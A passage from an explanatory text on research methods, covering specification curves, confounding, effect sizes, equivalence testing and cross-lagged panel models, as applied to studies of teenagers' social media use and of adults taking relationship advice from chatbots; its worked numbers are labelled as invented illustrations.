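The fourth change seems to matter most. Tom Metherell, a researcher at University College London who had worked in Orben's laboratory in 2021, reports in *On the 'overwhelming evidence' for social media destroying kids' brains* (2023) that the association for girls is −0.20 without the disputed controls and −0.01 with them. If he is right, the larger association depends almost entirely on the decision to leave those controls out.

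### Which analyses answer the question

A specification curve is useful only if its specifications are well chosen. Nettle, in *The place of sensitivity in your analysis strategy*, a chapter of a methods textbook, says that every analysis in a curve must be reasonable and must test the same question. Nobody learns much from hundreds of bad analyses that find nothing. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A traveler's guide to the multiverse*, argue that the method assumes the alternatives are arbitrary, though sometimes one is better justified than the rest.

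Orben and Przybylski asked whether digital technology in general is associated with lower well-being among teenagers. Haidt and Twenge ask whether social media is associated with depression among girls. Television is relevant only to the first question. Both questions are legitimate, but much of the public confusion came from treating an answer to the first as an answer to the second. Haidt complains that many news outlets reported that social media was no worse than eating potatoes, a comparison that Orben and Przybylski had made for digital technology as a whole.

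Semken and Rossell (2022), in *Specification analysis for technology use and teenager well-being*, reanalysed two of the surveys and found that the median had hidden opposite associations. In the British data, teenagers who used social media for seven or more hours a day had 2.7 times the odds of reporting depressive symptoms, compared with those who used none, but their parents had about half the odds of reporting serious difficulties. Averaging the two gives a result close to zero, which hides both associations. A study of chatbot advice that averaged Hannah's gain with Joel's loss would have the same problem.

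Critics have since accused Przybylski and Matti Vuorre of "blending" years, ages, countries and technologies in later work. Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) deny that they reported results for all years combined. Haidt and Rausch (2026) maintain in *Social media is harming adolescents* that the harm is large enough to show up in whole populations.

### Controls that may be part of the effect

Clarifying the research question does less to settle the disagreement about controls. The British controls include closeness to parents, the caregiver's psychological distress and the teenager's attitude to school. Feeling distant from her parents may lead a girl to spend more time online and also make her unhappier. Closeness is then a confounder, and omitting it makes social media look more harmful than it is. But social media may also take up the evenings she used to spend with her parents, and the resulting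 distance may make her unhappy. In that case closeness is a mediator, and controlling for it removes part of the harm the researchers set out to measure.

Semken and Rossell's simulations show that taking the median across analyses can produce a false effect when some analyses omit an important control variable. They generated data for 1,000 people with one treatment and one control variable, and set the treatment's true effect to zero. The analysis with the control variable estimated an effect of about 0 and the analysis without it about 1, so the median was about 0.5. The test on the median found a false effect in all 100 simulated data sets. They propose weighting each analysis by how well the data support it, a technique called Bayesian model averaging. This gave nearly all the weight to the analysis with the control variable and correctly returned an effect of zero.

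However, the same numbers would arise if the treatment changed the control and the control then changed the outcome. The true effect would then be 1, all of it through the control, but the weighting would return 0 with little uncertainty. A mediator predicts the outcome just as a confounder does, so researchers can't distinguish them by how well a model fits the data. They have to know whether the treatment or the control came first, or assign the treatment themselves.

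Neither side has shown which of the British controls are mediators. Metherell fairly criticizes Twenge and colleagues for offering no evidence that closeness to parents or attitudes to school carry the effect of social media. But keeping these variables as controls assumes that social media doesn't affect them. A teenager's Instagram use can't change her mother's ethnicity, but it could well change how close the two feel. The estimates of −0.20 and −0.01 are best read as resting on different assumptions, and the surveys can't show which assumption is correct.

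### A chatbot survey with 144 analyses

Suppose a team wants to know whether people who take relationship advice from chatbots have worse relationships. It surveys 2,000 people who have a partner, 1,300 of whom live with that partner. About 15% of each group leave at least one question blank. The last column shows what the team could reasonably commit to before seeing any answers.

| Choice | Options | Decision to record in advance |
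|---|---|---|
| Advice use (3) | Any use in the past six months; number of advice conversations a month; whether the person asks a chatbot before asking people | Number of conversations, since the feared harm builds up with use |
| Outcome (4) | Satisfaction; closeness; lack of conflict; time together | Satisfaction as the primary outcome |
| Controls (3) | None; age, sex, income and length of relationship; all of these plus how well the couple communicate | The second set, because advice could change how a couple communicate |
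| Sample (2) | Everyone; only people who live with their partner | Everyone |
| Missing answers (2) | Drop incomplete questionnaires; estimate the missing answers from the others | Estimate them, and describe the method |

The choices multiply to 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 analyses. The results below are invented, sorted by β, and rounded to two decimals. A negative β means that people who take more advice have worse relationships.

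| β | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of analyses | 1 | 6 | 17 | 30 | 36 | 30 | 17 | 6 | 1 |

Only two of the 144 results are statistically significant. Both use the yes-or-no measure of advice, take satisfaction as the outcome, include no controls and drop incomplete questionnaires. The stronger result, −0.06 with a p-value of about 0.047, covers people who live with their partner. The team could write that "among couples who live together, those who ask chatbots for advice are less satisfied". That would be true of the sample, and the team could defend each choice. People who live together have more to quarrel about, a yes-or-no question is easy to answer, and dropping incomplete questionnaires is common practice. A reader who never saw the other 143 results would have no reason to doubt the claim.

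The team may have tried an obvious analysis, found nothing, and then thought of a good reason to look at couples who live together, all without meaning to deceive anyone. Even if advice and relationships were unrelated, about 7 of 144 analyses would be significant on average, though the number would vary a lot because the analyses overlap. If they amounted to only 12 independent tests, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 46%.

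With the decisions in the last column, the main result is −0.02, far from significant. The team can still publish the whole curve beside it. Of the 144 estimates, 120 are negative, but they aren't independent evidence because they all come from the same 2,000 people. If 140 of 500 artificial curves with no association had medians at least as far from zero as the real one, the p-value for the whole curve would be 0.28, and the team should report that it found no clear association.

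By Nettle's rule, the four outcomes should not share one curve. Advice might bring a couple closer while reducing the time they spend together, and the median of a shared curve would hide both changes. The team would do better to publish a curve of 36 analyses for each outcome and say in advance which outcome is the main test.

Preregistration stops the results from influencing the choice of controls, though the choice may still be a poor one. It was less useful to Orben and Przybylski because the surveys they analyzed had been available to researchers for years, and, as Orben points out, nobody can prove that they have not already looked at such data. A team running a new survey about chatbots can register its plan before sending out the first questionnaire.

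### An error that every analysis shares

If confounders the survey never asked about, such as Joel's job loss, lowered every estimate by 0.05, the 144 results would run from −0.11 to −0.03. All would be negative, 132 would be significant, and hardly any artificial curve would have a median as low as −0.07. Despite this agreement, the advice might have had no effect, because no combination of the recorded controls can adjust for an unrecorded confounder. Reverse causation could produce the same misleading agreement.

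In *Social media and youth mental health*, Sewall and Parry (2024) used simulations and specification curves to show that models which ignore confounders can lead to biased conclusions about social media. Semken and Rossell give a similar caution about their own results, and note that a record of past depression, which they did not have, might change the estimates. In *But aren't the links between social media use and depression small*, Twenge counts three independent research groups that found significant links. But two of those groups, her own and Semken and Rossell's, analysed the same surveys as Orben and Przybylski. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the result came from one team's calculations, but a confounder missing from those surveys would have biased both analyses.

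## How large an effect has to be to matter

Even if researchers had measured every confounder and could be sure that screens made teenagers unhappier, they would still have to decide whether the effect was large enough to act on. Orben and Przybylski thought that 0.4% of the variation in well-being was too little, and they illustrated this by comparing screens with potatoes.

### What the potatoes show

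According to the University of Oxford's *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing, new study finds* (2019), regularly eating potatoes had nearly as negative an association with teenagers' well-being as screen use, and wearing glasses had a more negative one. Compared with screen use, the association was 2.7 times as strong for smoking marijuana and 4.3 times as strong for being bullied. Orben said that knowing how long a teenager spends on devices would not help her much to predict their well-being.

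She is right, and prediction is what the percentage measures. Variation here means the average squared distance between individual scores and the overall average. If Orben guessed each teenager's well-being from their technology use, instead of guessing the average for everyone, her squared errors would shrink by 0.4%. The figure does not mean that screens cause 0.4% of unhappiness or affect 0.4% of teenagers. Its square root is the correlation, r, which converts to Cohen's d for two groups of equal size:

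r = √0.004 ≈ 0.06

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) ≈ 0.13

If half of teenagers were heavy users and half light users, an association this strong would put the heavy users 0.13 standard deviations lower. The r of 0.06 is larger in magnitude than the survey's median β of −0.032, partly because squaring removes the minus signs, so positive and negative estimates no longer offset each other. Twenge (2020), in *Increases in Depression, Self-Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012*, objects that squaring distorts comparisons, since a correlation of 0.20 is twice as large as one of 0.10 but explains four times as much variation.

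The potato comparison, like the comparison with music, is a reason not to infer causes. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre lists the similar figures for potatoes and cycling among the researchers' reasons for doubting that technology is the cause. But the comparison does not show that a real effect of this size would be trivial.

Anyone can also choose a comparison to suit their case. Twenge points out that social media use among girls was more strongly associated with depression than heroin use was. Heroin ranks low because so few teenagers take it. If one teenager in 1,000 took a drug that raised the risk of depression from 10% to 50%, the drug would account for less than 0.2% of the variation in depression. The percentage depends on how common an exposure is as well as how harmful it is.

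A comparison with something adults could try to change is more useful. The World Happiness Report (2026) compares social media use with a sense of belonging at school. For girls in the UK and Ireland, the gain in life satisfaction from low to high belonging is four times the gain from high to low social media use. These are still correlations, but a school could use them to decide what to try first.

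### Twice the risk, 0.4% of the variation

Critics prefer to count people, and they often cite the finding that heavy users of social media in the British survey were about twice as likely to be depressed as light users or non-users. Heavy use can be associated with a doubled risk and still account for 0.4% of the variation in the same group, as in this example of 1,000 invented teenagers.

| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
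|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The heavy users have a 10% risk of depression, twice the 5% risk of everyone else. Heavy use accounts for only about 0.4% of the variation in depression, because 90 of the 100 heavy users are not depressed and 45 of the 55 depressed teenagers are not heavy users. If heavy use caused the whole difference in risk, it would have made five of the 1,000 teenagers depressed. That count is more useful to a parent or a government than the doubled risk or the share of variation.

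*Six facts about screens and teen mental health*, from the Institute for Family Studies, argues that anyone who dismisses the link between screen time and poor mental health as too small should also "give up on vaccinating our kids against polio". It is right that an effect can explain little of the variation and still matter. A vaccine that cut cases from 60 to 20 in 100,000 would prevent two-thirds of them while accounting for about 0.01% of the variation in who falls ill. But trials have shown that the polio vaccine prevents polio, whereas expressing a correlation between screen time and depression as a doubled risk doesn't show that screens cause depression, since depressed teenagers may simply spend more time online.

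The 0.4% figure includes television, while the doubling concerns social media alone. Twenge adds that non-users are often slightly worse off than light users, so well-being does not fall in a straight line as use rises.

### The chatbot result, counted in people

In the three-week trial, users of the agreeable chatbot were less satisfied with their social interactions than users of the neutral one, by d = 0.20. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, two formulas convert d into shares of users. In these formulas, Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below a point z standard deviations above its average.

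chance that a random person from the worse-off group scores lower than a random person from the other = Φ(d / √2)

share of the worse-off group below a line that 10% of the other group fall below = Φ(d − 1.28)

| d | Variation explained, two equal groups | Chance of scoring lower in a random pair | Share below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 0.06% | 51% | 11% |
| 0.13 | 0.4% | 54% | 12% |
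| 0.20 | 1.0% | 56% | 14% |
| 0.44 | 4.6% | 62% | 20% |

A loss of 0.19 points on a seven-point scale and four more people in 100 with low satisfaction are the same result, though the second sounds worse. The cutoff for low satisfaction would be about 4.5 out of 7, which is above the midpoint of the scale, so people below it are not necessarily unhappy. Ibrahim and colleagues appear to have calculated this d from the spread of people's averages over the three weeks. If so, the extra four in 100 had low satisfaction on average over that period, not just in one bad week.

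### Multiplying by millions

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that even small effects on individuals can "accumulate into meaningful consequences" across hundreds of millions of users. If 100 million people used an agreeable chatbot as the participants did, an extra four in 100 would be 4 million people. With a d of 0.05, the number would be 0.9 million. Across the trial's range of plausible values for d, from 0.04 to 0.36, it would be between 0.7 million and nearly 8 million.

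This argument requires the effect to be causal, because multiplying the effect also multiplies any error in it. If the result for satisfaction, an exploratory measure, was a fluke, the estimate of 4 million people has no basis. That estimate is also the number who would be spared if the chatbot became neutral, not if people stopped using chatbots. And few users have 12 long conversations about personal dilemmas in three weeks.

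Other effects must also not offset this one. An agreeable chatbot might make Hannah a little less satisfied with her friends but also talk her out of sending Joel a cruel message. Some effects could instead make the total larger. Twenge imagines Emma, a 13-year-old who doesn't use social media but has nobody to go out with because her friends are at home on Instagram. Similarly, if Hannah's friends take their troubles to chatbots, fewer of them will phone her, even if she never uses one. A trial that assigns chatbots to people who don't know each other would miss this.

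### Three paths after week three

The effect must also last. The table gives illustrative numbers for three ways a d of 0.20 at the end of week three could develop if people kept using the chatbot.

| Path | d after one year | Share below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Growth: a slow, steady rise | 0.40 | 19% |
| Plateau: no further change | 0.20 | 14% |
| Fading: the effect halves every six months | 0.05 | 11% |

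If the effect kept growing, it would have to grow more slowly than in the first three weeks. At the early rate, d would reach about 3.5 within a year, and almost everyone would fall below the line. Slower growth is plausible if people who enjoy their friends less also see them less, which weakens the friendships. The effect might level off if the chatbot raised people's standards once and continued use kept them high. It would fade if people got tired of praise, much as Kirk and colleagues' participants found relationship-seeking chatbots less engaging over the weeks.

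Three weeks of data can hardly distinguish the last two paths. The shift towards AI advice appeared early and then held steady, which looks like a plateau, but an effect that halves every six months loses only about 5% in two weeks, too little for a trial of this size to detect.

A single survey at the end of the year could mislead as well. On the fading path it would give a d of 0.05, although the average from week three onwards was about 0.11. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* similarly criticises annual surveys of teenagers, which could miss that a teenager was miserable in spring and recovered by autumn.

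### Deciding in advance what would matter

A smallest effect of interest is the smallest effect that researchers decide, before a study, would matter in practice. Without one, people can disagree about whether a d of 0.13 is tiny or alarming, and no further data will settle the argument. The threshold should be based on the consequences. A team might decide that three more people in 100 below the low-satisfaction line would justify changing a chatbot. That corresponds to a d of about 0.15, which was also the threshold in the experiment with warning labels. A ban would burden users more than a change of tone, so it should require a larger effect.

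An ordinary significance test cannot show that an effect is smaller than the threshold, because a small study can fail to detect an effect above it. Equivalence testing assumes that the effect is at least 0.15 in either direction, then tests whether the data rule this out. Researchers do this by calculating a 90% confidence interval and checking whether all of it lies between −0.15 and +0.15.

The next table applies this threshold to three outcomes from the three-week trial, with intervals estimated from the published results and group sizes. Ibrahim and colleagues did not set this threshold for these outcomes, so the table only illustrates the method.

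| Outcome | d | Approximate 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | −0.12 to 0.14 | Any average effect is too small to matter |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | −0.21 to 0.05 | Undecided |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 | −0.33 to −0.07 | Lower, but perhaps by too little to matter |

Neither of the first two results was statistically significant, but only the first is good evidence that the chatbot had no effect large enough to matter.

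### When the average hides a few

An average effect can pass an equivalence test while some users suffer badly. If five people in 100 each lose 1.5 points of satisfaction and the other 95 gain 0.08, the average change is almost zero. Platformer argues that broad studies of social media have this weakness, because their measures are too crude to capture intense harm to a minority of teenagers.

Effects can also differ between large groups. *Adolescent life satisfaction and social media use* (Twenge, Diomino and Rio, 2026) analysed a survey of more than 270,000 teenagers in 47 countries. Among girls, light users were the most satisfied, and satisfaction declined as use increased beyond that. Among boys, this pattern held in only some regions.

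Researchers can look for hidden harm as Luettgau and colleagues did, by comparing how many people in each randomly assigned group became much worse off. They can also name the people they expect to be most vulnerable, such as those with a controlling partner, and recruit enough of them. They have to name this subgroup in advance, or they could pick whichever one happened to look harmed.

### Safe products and national trends

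Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social Media Is Harming Young People*, distinguish two questions that people often confuse. The product-safety question is whether ordinary use puts young people at substantially higher risk of mental-health problems or regularly exposes them to serious direct harms, such as cyberbullying. The historical-trends question is whether the spread of social media in the early 2010s was a major cause of the rise in teenage depression, anxiety and self-harm that followed. Their example is Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who told the US Senate in 2024 that a National Academies report did not support the claim of changes "at the population level", though the same report has a long chapter on harms to individuals.

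Haidt and Rausch conclude that social media is not safe, and that it is harmful enough to have plausibly contributed substantially to the trend. One of their calculations uses a scale with an average of 51, a standard deviation of 7 and a cut-off for probable depression at 41. They raise every score by 0.22 standard deviations, the average gain in well-being from experiments in which people cut back on social media. On a bell curve, the share below the cut-off falls from 7.7% to 5.0%, or by about a third. This assumes that everyone gains equally, including the most depressed, and that a whole population would gain as much as the volunteers did.

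A small effect can produce a large trend if it reaches nearly everyone. This is a reply to the objection that the effects Haidt describes are negligibly small, one of several from six prominent critics collected in *Panic First, Evidence Later* (Grimes and Ohakpougwu, 2026). For example, Twenge reports that the share of American girls aged 12 to 17 with major depression rose from 13.1% in 2005 to 19.9% in 2017. On a bell curve, a shift of only 0.28 standard deviations among all girls would produce that rise.

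Another objection is harder to answer: the international data do not fit. The World Happiness Report's editors point to the rest of the world, where social media is equally prevalent but young people's happiness has not declined relative to adults'. This objection applies to the historical question of how far social media explains the trend, but it does not show that the product is safe. Nor does the point Odgers (2026) makes in *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation*, that guns, not Instagram, are the leading killer of American children. Jeff Hancock, a Stanford researcher, disagrees with Haidt on the historical question, but in Haidt, Hancock and Lim (2026), *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?*, both call for better measurement of the harms on each platform.

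For chatbot advice, the two questions could easily have different answers. Suppose one adult in ten used an agreeable chatbot for personal advice, and this caused a lasting drop of d = 0.20 in their relationship satisfaction. The share of all adults below the low-satisfaction line would rise from 10% to 10.4%. Researchers would struggle to detect that rise in national surveys, but in a country of 100 million adults it would mean about 400,000 more people with low satisfaction. Developers would have good reason to make the chatbot less agreeable, yet the effect could explain very little of any steep national decline in relationship satisfaction.

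## Panel studies and reverse causation

Researchers have followed chatbot users for about a year in two panel studies. The people who use chatbots most for company and advice may be lonelier because they turned to chatbots out of loneliness, as may also be true of the heavy users in the four-week ChatGPT trial. That would be reverse causation, where the supposed outcome causes the supposed cause. Repeated surveys help somewhat, since what a chatbot told someone in May cannot have caused how she felt in January, but the order of two answers is weaker evidence of causation than it appears.

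### A year of chatbots and loneliness

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months. Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months. These included asking for advice on life decisions, having regular social conversations and seeking companionship, according to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026). In each survey, 26–30% of participants reported such use.

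Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways, and the results differed.

| Measure | Did more chatbot use predict more loneliness later? | Did more loneliness predict more chatbot use later? |
|---|---|---|
| One question about feeling emotionally isolated | Yes | Yes |
| A broader measure of social connection | Not detectably | Yes |

Dunn thinks the results for the two measures differ because isolation is a passing feeling, while social connection is closer to a stable self-image, which chatbots would barely change in a few months. "We would expect the changes to be relatively subtle," she says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Her explanation is plausible, but one significant result and one non-significant result do not show that the two effects differ in size. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

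The study also didn't look specifically at relationship advice. It groups people who ask a chatbot whether to change jobs with people who treat it as a girlfriend, so it can't show which use is associated with isolation. It also measures feeling cut off from people in general, which is different from being unhappy with one person. Hannah could feel close to her friends all year while she and Joel drifted apart. Attrition (participants dropping out before the study ends) was high too. Only 979 people completed all four surveys, and another 466 completed three.

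### The cross-lagged panel model

To find out which of two things comes first, psychologists have mostly used the cross-lagged panel model. In a review of 270 articles from medical and psychological journals, it made up more than 90% of the models used to study two-way relations, according to Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*. It has one equation for each direction:

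isolation now = constant + b × isolation last time + c × chatbot use last time + other influences

chatbot use now = constant + g × chatbot use last time + h × isolation last time + other influences

In symbols, with Y for isolation, X for chatbot use and t for the number of the survey:

Yₜ = a + b·Yₜ₋₁ + c·Xₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Xₜ = f + g·Xₜ₋₁ + h·Yₜ₋₁ + uₜ

The coefficients b and g measure how far each answer carries over from one survey to the next. The cross-lagged coefficients, c and h, are the ones of interest. The model estimates c by comparing people who were equally isolated at the last survey, to see whether those who used chatbots more then are more isolated now. It estimates h by comparing people who used chatbots equally at the last survey, to see whether those who were more isolated then use chatbots more now. If h is clearly positive and c is close to zero, researchers tend to conclude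 that loneliness leads to chatbot use and not the other way round.

### Two traits and no effect

This comparison works only if people who gave the same answer last time are otherwise alike. *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* (Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman, 2015) showed that the comparison can mislead when people also differ in lasting ways.

Suppose everyone has a fixed tendency to ask chatbots for advice and a fixed tendency to feel isolated. The two tendencies correlate at 0.3, perhaps because shy people have more of both. Each tendency accounts for 60% of the variance in survey answers about it, and the other 40% is fluctuation unrelated to anything else. Neither chatbot use nor isolation affects the other.

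Two surveys of these people would give the following correlations:

isolation in the first survey with isolation in the second = 0.60

chatbot use with isolation, in the same survey or in different ones = 0.60 × 0.3 = 0.18

If all the answers are in standard deviations, the cross-lagged coefficient is:

c = (correlation of earlier use with later isolation − correlation of earlier with later isolation × correlation of earlier use with earlier isolation) / (1 − correlation of earlier use with earlier isolation, squared)

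c = (0.18 − 0.60 × 0.18) / (1 − 0.18²) = 0.072 / 0.968 ≈ 0.07

Because the example is symmetrical, h is also about 0.07. In a sample of 979 people, each coefficient would have a p-value of about 0.004. The researchers would report that chatbot use and loneliness increase each other, even though neither affects the other.

The error arises because a single answer is an imperfect guide to what someone is usually like. Take two women who felt equally isolated in January, one of whom uses chatbots much more. The heavier user is probably a little more isolated in general and happened to have a good month. By May she is back to normal, and the model's estimate of the chatbot's effect wrongly includes this change.

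The size of the error depends on how stable each measure is. If lasting differences between people made up 90% of the variance in a broader measure of poor social connection, the same calculation would give about 0.02 for the effect of chatbot use on poor connection and 0.09 for the reverse effect. With 979 people, only the second would be statistically significant. A simple cross-lagged model could therefore produce the whole pattern in Folk and Dunn's results even if neither affected the other.

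Lucas (2023), in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, simulated data under realistic assumptions and found that the model was very likely to detect effects that did not exist and sometimes underestimated real ones. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* reports a test on real data. The researchers ran the model on random pairs of variables from a large panel study, choosing pairs with correlations between 0.20 and 0.70. They found significant effects in 98% of the pairs, and the median effect was larger than the median in the published literature. Some of those variables may influence each other, but it is implausible that 98% of the pairs do.

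### Comparing people with their usual selves

Folk and Dunn describe their main result as increased use predicting increased isolation. To support a claim about change, researchers have to set aside lasting differences between people and estimate a within-person effect, which is the link between changes in one person's exposure and changes in that person's outcome. Within-person and between-person effects can have opposite signs. People who exercise regularly have fewer heart attacks than people who don't, but, as Usami notes, a bout of intense exercise can bring one on.

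Hamaker and colleagues proposed adding a random intercept for each person, a term that represents how far that person usually is from the group average. Suppose the people in a panel have two advice conversations a month on average and Hannah usually has four. In one month she has seven:

7 = 2 (group average) + 2 (Hannah's usual difference from it) + 3 (her change that month)

In symbols, μ and m are the group averages, and I and J are one person's lasting differences from them:

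Xₜ = μₜ + I + xₜ

Yₜ = mₜ + J + yₜ

The cross-lagged equations then apply only to the small letters, the departures from each person's usual level:

yₜ = b·yₜ₋₁ + c·xₜ₋₁ + eₜ

xₜ = g·xₜ₋₁ + h·yₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Now c shows whether someone who uses a chatbot more than she usually does is more isolated than usual at the next survey. In the example with two traits, the traits account for every correlation between one survey and the next, so once the model has removed them, c and h are both zero, as they should be.

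Researchers need at least three surveys to tell whether isolation reflects a lasting trait or a mood that carries over. With only two, either could produce a correlation of 0.60 between isolation in January and in May. If a third survey follows in September, a trait would give a correlation of 0.60 between January and September as well, while a mood that only carried over from one survey to the next would give 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36.

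Research on screen time changed its methods in the same way. Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski's 2019 study of British teenagers separated changes within each person from lasting differences between people, and found small effects in both directions. A later University of Manchester study, which also used random intercepts, surveyed 25,600 pupils aged roughly 12 to 15 every autumn from 2021 to 2023. Platformer reports that it found no evidence that a rise in a pupil's social media use or gaming led to more emotional difficulties a year later. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* applied the method to 1,923 older Dutch adults, with four waves between 2011 and 2022. More social use of the internet predicted slightly less loneliness later (β = −0.07), but loneliness did not predict later use. The effects may well depend on the user's age and the kind of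 use, such as browsing Instagram or emailing family.

*Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model*, a reply to Lucas, argues that it is premature to recommend random intercepts in every case and that adjusting for measured characteristics is often defensible. Random intercepts are a particular problem for studying long-run effects because they can absorb them. Suppose a chatbot soured Hannah's view of Joel in the two years before a study began, and her satisfaction has stayed low ever since. The model treats the damage as part of her usual level and removes it. Rohrer and Murayama (2023), in *These are not the effects you are looking for*, make the general point that within-person comparisons can miss effects that take longer to unfold than the study lasts. Such comparisons also need people's behaviour to change. In Folk and Dunn's panel, the average frequency of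 social chatbot use stayed about the same all year, so a within-person analysis has to rely on individual ups and downs.

A random intercept may not represent a lasting trait. *A note on the occurrence of the illusory between-person component* (2024) describes simulations showing that apparently stable differences can arise solely from changing influences that researchers left out. If Joel drank heavily throughout the study, for example, its effect on Hannah would look like part of her character. The random-intercept model also sometimes fails to work on the data. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times, but the model did not converge, meaning that the software could not settle on a set of estimates. The paper instead reports mixed results from a version of the simple model. Support from chatbots predicted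 less loneliness in one interval, but it also predicted more social anxiety, which in turn predicted more loneliness.

### A quarrel between two surveys

Comparing Hannah with herself over time removes the influence of anything that stays the same during the study, such as her upbringing, as long as its effect also stays the same. Things that change can still distort the comparison. In Rohrer and Murayama's example, a party makes people both more talkative and happier, so talking seems to cause happiness. Adjusting for how happy people were that day may not solve the problem, because the happiness from seeing old friends may build over several days.

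A quarrel can work the same way. Suppose that in April Joel lends their savings to his mother without asking Hannah. She consults the chatbot at once, but her satisfaction drops only over the summer, as it becomes clear that the money isn't coming back.

| Survey | Advice conversations a month | Satisfaction with the relationship (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| January | 4 | 5.5 |
| May | 7 | 5.4 |
| September | 4 | 5.0 |

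In May she uses the chatbot far more than usual and is almost as satisfied as before. Four months later she is much less satisfied. If many couples went through something similar, advice-seeking would predict a fall in satisfaction in a model with random intercepts, even though the loan caused both.

Researchers can reduce the problem by asking about such events. Folk and Dunn asked whether people had moved house, gone through a break-up, started a steady relationship or become a parent. Break-ups tended to precede a fall in social connection but not a rise in chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain the link between chatbot use and social connection. But a couple can quarrel for a year without any of these events happening, so researchers running a panel on relationship advice would have to ask about quarrels, money, illness and work in every survey.

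A panel study would also have to record when each problem started, because researchers should adjust for a quarrel that came before the advice but not for one that the advice caused. Over a year, a quarrel may lead someone to seek advice, which may lead to another quarrel. Epidemiologists handle such sequences with marginal structural models. These give extra weight to people whose behaviour was unusual given their history, such as those who quarrelled but did not seek advice, so that past quarrels no longer predict chatbot use in the weighted data. The method adjusts only for quarrels that the researchers recorded.

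### Surveys that come too late

If the effect of a burst of advice on a relationship halves every two months, a quarter of it remains after four months and less than 2% after a year. Folk and Dunn's surveys might just detect the remaining effect, but yearly surveys like those in Manchester would almost certainly miss it.

The Manchester researchers acknowledged that their design could not rule out shorter-term harm. Yet two of them, Qiqi Cheng and Neil Humphrey, later wrote that banning social media for under-16s was unlikely to affect teenagers' mental health in the long term. Platformer thinks this claim goes beyond their data, and it is right, because short-lived effects can add up to lasting harm if the behaviour never stops. A girl who scrolls for four hours every day from 12 to 15 could be worse off throughout, but a model of within-person change would not detect the harm if neither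 her scrolling nor her mood changed from one autumn to the next.

In a Finnish study, *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness*, Marttila, Koivula and colleagues (2026) surveyed 753 adults six times, at six-month intervals. Their dynamic panel model accounts for lasting differences between people and lets the two variables affect each other both within a survey period and from one period to the next. When people's internet use was more compulsive than usual, they were also lonelier than usual in the same survey, and the estimated effects were strong in both directions. The team found no effect six or 12 months later. They suggest that loneliness and internet use may affect each other within weeks or months, between one survey and the next.

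Links between variables within one survey again raise the question that panel studies were supposed to answer, which is what affects what. Muthén and Asparouhov (2024), in *Can Cross-Lagged Panel Modeling Be Relied on to Establish Cross-Lagged Effects?*, show that with three surveys, six different models fit any data set equally well. In one model, two variables affect each other only from one survey to the next. In another, they affect each other only within the same survey period. Two more have an immediate effect in one direction and differ only in that direction. Muthén and Asparouhov answer no to the question in their title, finding that panel data can often support a claim about the direction of an effect but seldom one about its timing.

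Folk and Dunn asked about both chatbot use and isolation over the past four months, which makes it even harder to establish which came first. Someone who felt cut off in January and turned to a chatbot in February would give the same answers in April as someone who started using a chatbot in January and felt cut off in February. Researchers could tell these two people apart with dated chat records or short weekly surveys, but the surveys would still have to continue for a year or more to detect a harm that builds slowly.

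### When the question is noisy

Measurement error can make reverse causation look like an effect of the chatbot, even in a model that perfectly removes each person's usual level. Suppose that feeling lonelier than usual makes people use chatbots more, but chatbots have no effect on loneliness. In each survey, changes in chatbot use and in true loneliness correlate at 0.4, and half of any rise in loneliness carries over to the next survey. The table shows what researchers would find with more or less noisy measures of loneliness.

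| Share of the variance in loneliness answers that is noise | Apparent effect of chatbot use on later loneliness |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 10% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.08 |

The last figure uses the same formula as before. Noise reduces the correlation between chatbot use and measured loneliness in the same survey from 0.4 to 0.283, the correlation between measured loneliness in one survey and the next from 0.5 to 0.25, and the correlation between use and later measured loneliness from 0.2 to 0.141:

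c = (0.141 − 0.25 × 0.283) / (1 − 0.283²) ≈ 0.08

The model is meant to compare people who were equally lonely at the previous survey, but it adjusts only for their answers to a noisy question. Among people who gave the same answer, the heavier chatbot users were actually lonelier, which is why they used chatbots more. Part of that loneliness persists until the next survey, where it looks like an effect of their chatbot use.

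Folk and Dunn found effects in both directions when they measured loneliness with a single question, but only an effect of loneliness on later chatbot use with a broader measure. Because a single question is usually noisier than a scale that combines several, one would expect this pattern if lonely people turn to chatbots and the chatbots do them no harm. One would also expect it if chatbots deepen a passing feeling of isolation, as Dunn believes. Noise in people's reports of their own chatbot use could create a false link from loneliness to later use, but that link appeared with both measures. The study is therefore better evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots than that chatbots make them lonelier.

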